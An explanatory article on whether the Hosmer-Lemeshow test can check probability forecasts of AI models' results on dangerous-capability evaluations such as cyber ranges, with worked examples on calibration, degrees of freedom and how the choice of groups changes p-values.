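# Can the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test Certify Predicted Probabilities for Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI Models?

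## Calibration and the predictions to be checked

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a set of tasks that measures whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack. AI companies and government institutes run these evaluations on new models, and researchers have begun to predict the results as probabilities. Biostatisticians often use the Hosmer-Lemeshow test to check predicted probabilities, such as the probability that a patient will die or relapse. The test sorts predictions into groups, usually ten, and compares the predicted and observed number of events in each. Whether it can also check predictions about AI evaluations depends first on what exactly people predict and on what it means for a probability to be right.

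### Why predict an evaluation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. The hardest as of December 2026 is Zero Energy. An earlier range, The Last Ones, imitated a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do but doesn't establish what a user of the public product could get them to do.

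AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer than it did (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). With a good estimate of the model's probability of success before the work began, AISI might have spent those months building a harder test.

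Running the tests also costs money, though the amount varies widely. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and $429. These amounts are small next to the cost of staff time, but they grow with the number of tasks and repetitions. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) considers a 100-task benchmark with ten outcomes per task, which requires 1,000 full runs, or about 100 million input tokens (word fragments) at 100,000 per run. Estimating the difficulty of the same tasks from their descriptions takes about 4 million tokens. An evaluator with trustworthy estimates could reserve full runs for tasks whose outcome is in doubt.

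An early probability is also useful because safeguards take time to build. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the cyber capability level above "High" in its safety framework. The evidence came from evaluations in the preceding few days. OpenAI then tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. If someone had given this outcome a credible 40% probability in the spring, much of the security work could have started then.

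### Attempts, suites and thresholds

"The probability that the model passes" can refer to quite different events.

The smallest event to predict is success on one attempt at one task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in the spring of 2026 a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step task The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Each attempt succeeds or fails, so it gives one outcome to compare with a predicted probability. A suite of 50 tasks with ten attempts at each would give 500 outcomes, although ten attempts at one task are less informative than single attempts at ten different tasks.

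An attempt prediction has to specify the task, the model and the conditions. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines a task's success probability relative to a particular agent and grader, since another agent may succeed more or less often on the same task. The conditions include the token budget, because a prediction that is right under one budget can be badly wrong under another. Under AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 had a perfect record on only five of the six longest tasks in the institute's suite of short, self-contained cyber problems. Once AISI lifted the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt.

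The next quantity to predict is the model's success rate on a whole suite. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports average success rates of 100% on network attack simulation and 52% on evasion, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecasts such rates for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and two other suites. Each model yields only one rate per suite, however many attempts went into it. Because a rate is not a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who wants to assign a probability must first define an event, such as "the rate will exceed 90%".

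A suite rate also doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across tasks. A model can score 50% by having an even chance on every task, or by always solving half the tasks and never solving the rest. A prediction of 0.5 for the suite is correct in both cases, but only the second kind of model can reliably do some dangerous things.

The largest event is a model crossing a threshold that counts as passing the whole evaluation. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. No single score determines whether a model meets this threshold. OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert-led assessments of Astra before concluding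 in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that the model met it. For more than three weeks before that, the official answer had been "cannot rule out", so the outcome itself took time to establish.

Outcomes of this kind are scarce. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. It placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, Astra at Critical in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical in November. One company and one type of harm thus yield a handful of outcomes a year, while an afternoon of short tasks yields hundreds. A good record of predicting whether attempts succeed only partly supports predictions about thresholds, because those also depend on how successes on separate tasks combine into an attack and on how experts interpret the evidence.

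### Calibration and discrimination

Predicted probabilities have *calibration* if, among the cases given probability p, a share p succeed. In symbols, with Y = 1 for a success and Y = 0 for a failure,

P(Y = 1 | predicted p) = p

for every value of p that the forecaster uses. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, trace the idea to weather forecasting. If it stays dry after an 80% forecast of rain, the forecast was not thereby wrong. Over a long run of days with an 80% forecast, though, it should rain on about 80% of them. Calibration is therefore a property of many predictions together, and nobody can read it off a single one.

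Calibration matters because people act on predicted probabilities. Suppose the loss is 1 unit if safeguards are installed on a model that turns out not to need them, and 4 units if they are missing from a model that does. The rule that minimises expected loss, in the form Silva Filho and colleagues give, is to install safeguards whenever the probability of the dangerous capability exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If a forecaster announces 0.1 when the true probability is 0.3, people following this rule will leave out safeguards they should have installed.

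*Discrimination* is the ability to rank likely successes above unlikely ones. A forecaster can have either discrimination or calibration without the other. For example, a model might attempt four tasks 100 times each, while three invented forecasters predict its probability of success on each task.

| Task | Successes in 100 attempts | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
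| 1 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Forecaster A gives every attempt a 0.5 probability of success, and 200 of the 400 attempts succeed, so A is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Forecaster B ranks the tasks perfectly but is poorly calibrated, expecting 369 successes when there are 200. Forecaster C is perfectly calibrated and also ranks the tasks perfectly.

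The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so even a high AUC is not evidence of calibration. A's AUC is 0.5, the value for guessing. B and C both score 0.75, because B's inflated predictions come in the same order as C's correct ones.

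AUC is commonly used to evaluate predictions about AI agents, and it is the main measure in *Agent psychometrics* (2026), a study of coding tasks. It can make predictions look better than they are, even when only their ranking matters. Krsteski and Meyer pooled the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks and assigned every task the same difficulty, which removed all information about the tasks. The AUC was still 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task.

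### The logistic model

Many predicted probabilities come from a logistic model. It works with the odds of success, p/(1 − p), and assumes that their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is a weighted sum of the inputs:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

which lies between 0 and 1 whatever the inputs are. The analyst chooses the weights b that make the outcomes already seen most probable.

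AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.386. If the log-odds fall by 0.5 each time the expert's time doubles (a weight invented for this example), then a 64-minute task, which is two doublings longer, has log-odds of 1.386 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.386. The predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.386), or about 0.60.

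Krsteski and Meyer use an even simpler version, in which the log-odds equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the predicted probability is one half.

The formula may be wrong. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard, so a task's difficulty for a model must depend on more than expert time. The log-odds might also follow a curve instead of a straight line. In either case, even a carefully fitted model can give wrong probabilities for some tasks, and a test is meant to detect such errors.

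### Null hypotheses, p-values and power

Observed shares rarely match predictions exactly. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of the forecasts gave a probability between 40% and 49%, and rain followed 8 of those, or 53%. The gap could be luck rather than underestimation, because even if the chance of rain had been exactly 45% each time, it would have rained on 8 or more of the 15 occasions about one time in three. A statistical test is a rule for deciding when a gap is too large to put down to luck.

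The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a statement we assume is true unless the data provide strong evidence against it. Here, the null hypothesis is that the predictions are calibrated. Suppose a forecaster had given Mythos Preview a 0.8 probability of success on each of its ten attempts at The Last Ones. The null hypothesis would then be that each attempt had a 0.8 chance of success, independent of the others.

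The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as inconsistent with the null hypothesis as the observed data, if the null hypothesis is true. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. If its true chance of success were 0.8, it would succeed six or fewer times 12% of the time, so the p-value is 0.12. By convention, analysts reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would not reject it here. The p-value is not the probability that the forecaster's predictions are right, because its calculation assumes that they are.

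The *Type I error rate* is how often a test rejects calibrated predictions. In this example, the 5% convention means rejecting the forecast of 0.8 after five or fewer successes. If the forecast is correct, this happens about 3% of the time.

*Power* is how often a test rejects predictions that are wrong in a stated way. If the forecaster said 0.8 but the true chance was 0.6, ten attempts would produce five or fewer successes, the result needed to reject the forecast, only 37% of the time. That is a large error for anyone planning safeguards, and the test would usually miss it. With 100 independent attempts, the same kind of test would catch it more than 99% of the time.

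A test that covers many predictions at once has to combine many gaps between observed and expected results, and statisticians use the *chi-square distribution* for this. If k independent quantities each follow the standard normal bell curve, the sum of their squares follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. The sum averages k, and with k = 4 it exceeds 9.49 one time in twenty. The distribution suits counts of successes because the gap between the observed and expected number in a group, divided by its standard deviation, roughly follows the bell curve when the group is large. The approximation becomes poor when few successes or few failures are expected.

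When only a few models are tested, a forecaster's threshold predictions can pass even if the outcomes are far from what was predicted. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five new models a probability of 0.2 of reaching the Critical level, and three of them reach it, three times the expected number. If the five outcomes are independent, the p-value is 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff, so the forecaster passes. A pass on so little data gives little reassurance, though a pass on a few hundred attempts might mean a good deal.

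## How the Hosmer-Lemeshow test works

### The problem of unique cases

A logistic model with only a few yes-or-no inputs is easy to check. If it uses smoking and diabetes to predict death, there are four combinations of inputs, and a study of 400 patients might have about 100 people in each. Everyone in a combination has the same predicted probability, so an analyst can compare the predicted and observed deaths in each one. The Pearson test divides each squared difference by its variance and adds up the results. The deviance test compares the same numbers using likelihoods. Both tests use the chi-square distribution, which works because each combination has many people.

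If the model also includes age in days or exact weight, almost every patient has a unique combination of inputs. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms...*, calls such data sparse, as opposed to grouped. Each combination now holds one outcome y, either 0 or 1, and the Pearson statistic becomes

X² = Σ (y − p)² / [p(1 − p)].

For a patient with p = 0.5, the term is 1 whether the patient lives or dies, so it carries no information about the prediction. For a patient with p = 0.05, it is 19 if the patient dies and about 0.05 if the patient survives. Neither term behaves like the square of a normally distributed variable. A larger study doesn't help, because each new patient has a new combination of predictor values.

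Comparing the Pearson statistic with the wrong distribution can change the p-value substantially. Hosmer et al. (1997), in *A Comparison of Goodness-of-Fit Tests for the Logistic Regression Model*, predicted low birth weight in 189 births from the mother's age, weight, race and smoking. The Pearson statistic was 180.8. Standard software compared it with a chi-square distribution on 183 degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 366, and gave a p-value of 0.53. Hosmer et al. estimated that the statistic's actual variance was about 25. With the correct mean and variance, the p-value was 0.10.

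In *Goodness of fit tests for the multiple logistic regression model*, Hosmer and Lemeshow (1980) proposed grouping cases by predicted probability instead of by inputs. An old non-smoker and a young smoker who both have a predicted risk of about 0.2 may then be in the same group. The analyst chooses the number of groups, so each group grows as the study grows, and the chi-square distribution becomes usable again. However, a group may contain very different kinds of cases, whose errors can cancel.

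### The procedure

The test of calibration has six steps.

1. Sort the cases from the lowest predicted probability to the highest.
2. Cut the sorted list into g groups, usually ten.
3. Add up the predicted probabilities in each group. The sum, E, is the expected number of successes.
4. Count the successes that actually occurred in each group, O.
5. For each group, square the gap O − E and divide it by n p̄(1 − p̄), where n is the number of cases in the group and p̄ = E/n is their mean prediction.
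6. Add the g results to get the statistic C, and find the probability that a chi-square variable is at least that large. This is the p-value.

In one formula, with the sum running over the groups,

C = Σ (O − E)² / [n p̄(1 − p̄)].

The denominator is the variance of the number of successes in n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p̄. So each term is the square of a gap measured in standard deviations, and a calibrated group contributes about 1 on average.

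Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2023), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, write the statistic in another common form, with one term for successes and one for failures:

(O − E)² / E + (O′ − E′)² / E′,

where O′ and E′ are the observed and expected failures. The two forms are equal. One success too many is one failure too few, so both gaps have the same square, and 1/(n p̄) + 1/(n(1 − p̄)) equals 1/(n p̄(1 − p̄)). The second form makes it easier to see that a group needs enough expected failures as well as enough expected successes.

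The denominator equals a group's true variance only if all the predictions in the group are equal. Suppose a group has ten cases at 0.5 and ten at 0.9. Their mean is 0.7, so the formula uses a variance of 20 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 4.2. The true variance is 10 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.09 = 3.4. Dividing by 4.2 makes any gap between the observed and expected counts look a little less surprising than it is. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) describes a later variant, the Pigeon-Heyse test, that corrects each group's variance for the spread of its predictions.

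### Equal-sized groups and fixed cutpoints

There are two standard ways to carry out step 2. The statistic C uses groups of equal size. With ten groups, the first contains the tenth of cases with the lowest predictions, the second contains the next tenth, and so on. Medical papers call these groups "deciles of risk". The statistic H has the same formula but uses fixed cutpoints, usually 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, so the first group contains all predictions below 0.1, however many there are.

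The two grouping methods can divide the same data very differently. Lemeshow (2018), in *Assessing Calibration of Logistic Regression Models*, fits a model to 200 intensive-care patients, 40 of whom died. The first four of his ten equal-sized groups hold 80 patients, all with predictions below 0.07, so H would put all 80 in its first group. The last equal-sized group runs from just above 0.46 to 0.96, a range that H would divide among six groups.

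Fixed cutpoints can also leave groups empty, which gives the test fewer groups and fewer degrees of freedom. This happened in the birth-weight study, where H had only eight groups. Most software computes C, and "the Hosmer-Lemeshow test" nearly always means C with ten groups unless otherwise specified.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster predicts a model's success on 100 independent tasks, with one attempt at each. The forecaster gives ten tasks a probability of 0.05, ten a probability of 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. Grouping the tasks by equal size or by fixed cutpoints then gives the same ten groups, so C and H are equal. The outcomes are invented.

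| Prediction | Tasks | Expected successes | Observed successes | Variance | Contribution to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.475 | 4.74 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.275 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.875 | 3.33 |
| 0.35 | 10 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.275 | 0.11 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.475 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 5.5 | 7 | 2.475 | 0.91 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 6.5 | 6 | 2.275 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 7.5 | 8 | 1.875 | 0.13 |
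| 0.85 | 10 | 8.5 | 8 | 1.275 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.475 | 0.53 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 56 | | 11.92 |

In the first row, the gap is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Its square is 2.25, and dividing by 10 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.475 gives 4.74. The ten contributions add up to 11.92.

The forecaster made these predictions before seeing any outcomes, so the test compares C with a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom. A variable with that distribution is 11.92 or more 29% of the time, so the p-value is 0.29. This is far above 0.05, so the test does not reject the predictions. It would have rejected them if C were above 18.31.

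Yet the model succeeded on 10 of the 30 tasks that the forecaster rated least likely to succeed, compared with an expected 4.5. An evaluator who had skipped full runs on those 30 tasks because they looked too hard would have missed 10 tasks the model could do.

The test passes these predictions partly because good agreement among the likelier tasks offsets poor agreement among the unlikely ones. The first three groups contribute 9.83 to C, more than three times the average for three calibrated groups. The other seven contribute only 2.09, compared with an average of about 7 for seven calibrated groups.

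The test also squares each gap, which discards its direction. If the second and third groups had given no successes, instead of 3 and 5, their gaps would have been −1.5 and −2.5 instead of 1.5 and 2.5, and C would still be 11.92. The 30 least likely tasks would then have given 2 successes instead of 10, which is a very different finding for a dangerous-capability evaluation. Gaps in the same direction across three neighbouring groups are stronger evidence of a problem than gaps in different directions, but C is the same for both. Merging those three groups before the test would have kept the pattern visible, so the result depends on how the tasks are divided into groups.

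### Degrees of freedom

The right number of degrees of freedom depends on whether the outcomes in the test also helped to produce the predictions.

If the analyst did not fit the model to the outcomes used in the test, as in the example, the g groups give g roughly independent squared gaps, and C has about g degrees of freedom. If the analyst did fit the model to those outcomes, the gaps are smaller, because fitting adjusts the weights to bring the predictions close to the outcomes. C then has about g − 2 degrees of freedom. With ten groups, the cutoff for rejection at the 5% level falls from 18.31 to 15.51.

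The 2 in g − 2 is not a count of the model's weights. Surjanovic, Lockhart and Loughin (2023), in *A generalized Hosmer–Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test...*, set out the theory behind it. For a correct model with d weights, including the intercept b₀, C in large samples follows the distribution of

χ²(g − d) + λ₁χ²(1) + … + λ_d χ²(1),

where χ²(k) is a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom. The numbers λ depend on the distribution of the inputs and on the true weights, so they differ from one study to the next. Hosmer and Lemeshow simulated data from correct models and found that the λ terms together behaved roughly like a chi-square variable with d − 2 degrees of freedom. Adding the g − d from the first term gives g − 2. The theory requires more groups than weights, a condition that, as Surjanovic and colleagues point out, descriptions of the test often omit. A ten-group test of a model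 with 15 weights does not meet it.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory therefore call g − 2 an empirical simplification. Later simulations mostly support it. Hosmer and colleagues generated data from correct models in nine settings, with 100 or 500 cases and 500 repetitions each. At the 5% level, C rejected the correct model between 3.2% and 6.4% of the time, which is within sampling error of 5% for 500 repetitions. H's rejection rates varied more, from 1.6% to 9.4%. Canary, Blizzard and colleagues, in *A Comparison of the Hosmer-Lemeshow, Pigeon-Heyse, and Tsiatis Goodness-of-fit Tests*, also found that C followed its usual reference distribution when the groups were deciles of risk.

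It is easy to use the wrong number of degrees of freedom, because software often assumes that the model was fitted to the same data. Stata's *estat gof* command adjusts the degrees of freedom for other data only if the user specifies the "outsample" option. In the worked example, an analyst who used eight degrees of freedom would get a p-value of 0.15 instead of 0.29. The conclusion would be the same, but with a C of 17 the analyst would reject predictions that should have passed.

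### Why a fitted model gets the total right

In the worked example, the forecaster expected 50 successes and the AI model achieved 56. A logistic model with an intercept cannot show such a gap on the data used to fit it.

The fitting procedure chooses the weights that maximise the log-likelihood,

Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Raising the intercept b₀ slightly raises every prediction. For each success, the log-likelihood then grows at the rate 1 − p, and for each failure it shrinks at the rate p. Both cases fit the expression y − p, so the total rate of change is Σ(y − p). At the maximum this rate must be zero, which means

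Σy = Σp.

The observed and expected totals are therefore equal, whether or not the model is correct. In Lemeshow's intensive-care data, the expected deaths in the ten groups run from 0.1 to 16.1 and add up to 40, the number of patients who died. So in the data used to fit the model, if one group has more successes than expected, at least one other must have fewer.

The same argument applies to the other weights and gives Σ(y − p)x = 0 for every input x. The deviance fails when every case is unique because these equations allow an analyst to calculate it from the fitted probabilities alone, so it no longer compares those probabilities with the individual outcomes.

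They also hide a common kind of error, predictions that are too extreme. One can check for this by fitting a new logistic model whose only input is the log-odds of the old predictions. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 mean that the predictions need no correction of this kind, while a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. But Nattino, Lemeshow and colleagues (2017) note in *Assessing the calibration of dichotomous outcome models with the calibration belt* that on the fitting data the intercept is always 0 and the slope is always 1. This is because the original fit has already found the best weights, so rescaling them cannot improve it.

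Their example shows how misleading this can be. They fitted a model with 15 inputs to 750 intensive-care patients and checked it with a related test that fits a curve instead of forming groups. The p-value was 0.21 on those patients but below 0.0001 on 250 others from the same dataset, because the model underestimated risk for the safest patients and overestimated it for the sickest. Predictions about AI evaluations should likewise be checked against outcomes that weren't used to produce them.

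### Small expected counts

The usual rule of thumb is that every group needs at least five expected successes and five expected failures for the chi-square approximation to hold.

The worked example breaks this rule in all ten groups. In the first group, two successes among ten tasks with a probability of 0.05 contribute 4.74 to C. A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds that value 3% of the time, but two or more successes occur 8.6% of the time, so the approximation makes the result look rarer than it is. To expect five successes at a probability of 0.05, the forecaster would need 100 tasks in that group, or 1,000 tasks across ten equal groups.

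The whole statistic is less affected, because C adds up ten groups and some of the errors average out. If the forecaster's predictions are correct, C has a mean of exactly 10, as it should, and a variance of 22.5 instead of 20. In simulations by Hosmer and colleagues, C still rejected correct models only 3.4% to 6.1% of the time with 100 cases, or ten per group, so the rule of five is stricter than it needs to be for data like these.

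A single outcome matters more when some expected counts are close to zero. In the first of Lemeshow's ten groups, the expected number of deaths among 20 patients was 0.1, and none occurred. The test statistic, C, was 4.00, with a p-value of 0.86. If one of those patients had died and the predictions had stayed the same, that group alone would have added about 8 to C, and the p-value would have dropped to about 0.15. The chance of such a death is about one in ten if the model is right. Predictions for the most dangerous tasks can be even smaller than those in this group.

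An analyst can merge neighbouring groups until the expected counts are large enough. Lemeshow warns that this lowers the test's power, and that with fewer than six groups the test will almost always indicate a good fit. *A cautionary note about assessing the fit of logistic regression models* examined several commonly used software packages and found that none warned about low expected counts.

### Many parameters

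The approximation can also fail when a model has many weights relative to the size of its fitting data. The more weights there are, the more closely the fitted predictions can follow the outcomes, including their random variation. This shrinks the gaps, but the denominator n p̄(1 − p̄) is not adjusted for the number of weights, so C becomes too small and the test rejects too rarely.

Surjanovic and colleagues found a large effect in simulations of Poisson regression, which predicts counts, such as the number of infections, instead of yes-or-no outcomes. They applied the Hosmer-Lemeshow formula, changing only the variance. All the fitted models had the correct form, so a 5% test should have rejected 5% of them. With 100 cases, the rejection rate was 0.050 for models with 2 parameters, 0.012 with 20 and 0.001 with 50. The mean of the statistic should have stayed at 8 but fell from 8.05 to 3.85.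 With 500 cases, the rejection rate fell only to 0.030.

These figures do not carry over directly to logistic models. Surjanovic and Loughin (2021), in *Improving the Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test in Large Models with Replicated Trials*, simulated logistic models with 500 outcomes and up to 25 parameters. The false-rejection rate again fell as the number of parameters grew, but only when several outcomes shared identical or almost identical inputs. The fall was steeper with ten outcomes per set of inputs than with five. Raising the number of groups to 26, more than the number of parameters, did not solve the problem.

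Evaluation data often have this structure. Ten attempts at each of 50 tasks give 500 outcomes but only 50 sets of task inputs, which is one of the designs that Surjanovic and Loughin simulated. A model with 25 weights has one for every two tasks, so it can match much of the variation between tasks, even where that variation is due to chance. The test then rejects correct models less often, but it also loses power to detect wrong ones. Surjanovic and Loughin say that keeping an inadequate model is arguably worse than rejecting an adequate one when life-and-death decisions depend on the model's probabilities.

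Their remedy is the generalized Hosmer-Lemeshow test. It uses the same groups and the same gaps, but replaces the separate denominators with a matrix that accounts for the number of weights and for the correlations that fitting creates between groups. In symbols, if S is the list of gaps O − E, each divided by the square root of the total number of cases, the statistic is

SᵀΣ⁺S,

where Σ is the estimated covariance matrix of S and Σ⁺ its pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that exists even when the gaps must add up to zero. For logistic models, the statistic usually has g − 1 degrees of freedom. In the Poisson simulations with 100 cases, its false-rejection rate stayed between 0.044 and 0.056 all the way from 2 to 50 parameters.

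Surjanovic and Loughin advise analysts with small or moderate samples to divide the number of outcomes by the number of distinct sets of inputs. A ratio of five or more indicates enough repetition to distort the ordinary test, and the suite of 50 tasks has a ratio of ten. But the generalized test can reject too many correct models when they are very complex for the sample size.

None of this applies when the outcomes are new. Nobody fitted the weights to them, so the reference distribution has g degrees of freedom whether the model has two weights or 50, provided the outcomes are independent and the groups are large enough. If the model fitted chance patterns in its old data too closely, its predictions for the new tasks will be worse, and the test may detect this.

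## How the choice of groups changes the result

An analyst who runs the Hosmer-Lemeshow test has to decide how many groups to form, and whether they should hold equal numbers of cases or have evenly spaced cutpoints. The software usually determines which group receives a prediction that falls exactly on a cutpoint and how cases with the same prediction are ordered, and few analysts see these choices. Each of the four choices can change the p-value, sometimes from a comfortable pass to a clear rejection, even though the predictions and outcomes stay the same.

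### Regrouping the 100 tasks

In the worked example, a forecaster predicted a model's success on 100 tasks, ten at each of ten probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95. With ten groups of ten, C was 11.92 and the p-value was 0.29. The same tasks can be grouped in other ways. Because the forecasts were not fitted to these outcomes, the test has as many degrees of freedom as there are groups in each case.

| Groups | Tasks in each group | C | p-value |
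|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50, 50 | 2.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 30, 40, 30 | 7.97 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 20, 60, 20 | 5.60 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 20 each | 6.15 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 10 each | 11.92 | 0.29 |

The test rejects the predictions at the 5% level only when the tasks are divided into groups of 30, 40 and 30. The first group contains the 30 tasks with the lowest predicted probabilities of success, and has 4.5 expected successes and 10 observed. Its mean prediction is 0.15, so the variance is 30 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 3.825, and the group adds 5.5²/3.825 = 7.91 to the test statistic. The middle group has 20 expected and 20 observed successes, so it adds nothing. The last group has 25.5 expected and 26 observed, and adds 0.5²/3.825 = 0.065. The statistic is therefore 7.97, just above the cutoff of 7.81 for three degrees of freedom.

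With ten groups, those first 30 tasks form three groups with gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The squares of these gaps add up to 2.25 + 2.25 + 6.25 = 10.75. Merging the three groups gives a single gap of 5.5, whose square is 30.25. The merged group's variance is only about the sum of the three separate variances, so merging neighbouring groups whose gaps have the same sign strengthens the evidence of miscalibration.

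Merging neighbouring groups hides their gaps when the gaps have opposite signs. The four original groups in the middle have gaps of −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to zero. The position of the cutpoints therefore matters even when the number of groups stays the same. Dividing the tasks into groups of 20, 60 and 20 moves the tasks predicted at 0.25 into the large middle group. Those tasks had twice the expected number of successes, and the p-value rises from 0.047 to 0.13 when they are moved.

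### Cancellation within a group

Cancellation can hide much larger errors. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 tasks a probability of 0.2 and another 50 a probability of 0.4, but the first 50 succeed 40% of the time and the second 50 succeed 20% of the time. If all 100 tasks form one group, there are 30 expected successes and 30 observed, so C is 0. If each set of 50 forms its own group, the first has 20 successes instead of the expected 10 and contributes 10²/8 = 12.5 to C. The second has 10 instead of 20 and contributes 10²/12 = 8.33. C is then 20.83 and the p-value is 0.00003.

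In general, let πᵢ be the true probability of success for case i and pᵢ its prediction. With fixed groups, the test can only check whether

Σ (πᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

within each group. Ten groups give ten such equations. If the errors satisfy all ten, the test has almost no power to detect them, however many cases there are. A different grouping gives different equations, so it checks for different errors.

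Using more groups makes errors less likely to cancel within a group, but it also makes the test noisier. The swapped predictions raise C by a little over 20 on average with two, ten or twenty groups, provided no group mixes the two kinds of task. For calibrated predictions, the standard deviation of C is √(2g), where g is the number of groups. It rises from 2 with two groups to 4.5 with ten and 6.3 with twenty, so the same error becomes harder to detect.

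The best number of groups depends on the shape of the error, which the analyst doesn't know. Ebrahim, Khattab and El-Kotory (2026), in *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links*, simulated 4,000 cases in which each run of 25 neighbouring cases had its own upward or downward error. A corrected version of the test detected these errors 42% of the time with well over a hundred groups, but only 20% with ten. Fewer groups work better for smooth errors, which keep the same direction over long stretches of the scale. In data on 8,873 patients, the test missed a clear misfit under a widely used rule that raises the number of groups with the sample size. The same researchers found the misfit with groups of 25 patients and a better reference distribution.

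### The number of groups in published work

Paul Allison, who teaches statistics seminars, published an example in which the test gave the same model p-values of 0.0499 with eight groups, 0.11 with nine and 0.64 with eleven. *A Study on Reproducibility and the Reliability of the Hosmer-Lemeshow Test* (2025) cites this example as a reason for concern and examines how often the number of groups changes the result in practice. Yang and Yang rebuilt nine logistic models from seven published papers and tested each one with every number of groups from 5 to 16.

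Eight models passed with all 12 group counts and one failed with all 12, so the number of groups never changed the verdict. This is the best evidence that the number of groups often matters little, but nine models are a small sample, and most had p-values that could change a lot without crossing 0.05. The p-value for a single model varied by as much as 0.6. One model had a p-value of 0.30 with ten groups and 0.07 with eight.

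None of the seven papers stated how many groups it had used, so readers could not repeat the test exactly. For one model of more than 76,000 cases, Yang and Yang's data matched the paper's description, and they reproduced the model's weights. The paper reported a p-value of 0.130, but they got 0.970 with ten groups. They think differences in how software carries out the test probably explain such gaps.

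### Where the cutpoints fall

In the birth-weight study by Hosmer and colleagues, the test gave a p-value of 0.127 with equal-sized groups and 0.349 with fixed cutpoints, for the same model and the same 189 births. Fixed cutpoints can leave groups empty, so slightly more cautious predictions may change the degrees of freedom as well as the groups.

There are several ways to form equal-sized groups, so deciding to use them doesn't fully determine the test result. Hosmer and colleagues ran the ten-group test on the birth-weight model in six statistical packages. They first added a random number between 0 and 1 to each mother's age and weight so that ties couldn't explain any differences in the results. All six packages produced the same model coefficients and standard errors and used eight degrees of freedom for the test.

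| Package | C | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| BMDPLR | 18.11 | 0.020 |
| SYSTAT | 14.70 | 0.065 |
| LogXact | 13.08 | 0.109 |
| Stata | 12.59 | 0.127 |
| Statistix | 12.11 | 0.147 |
| SAS | 11.83 | 0.159 |

The test rejected the model at the 5% level in one of six packages, which differed only in the algorithm that chose the cutpoints. The 189 births cannot be split into ten equal groups, and even if nine groups hold 19 births and one holds 18, the smaller group can be any of the ten.

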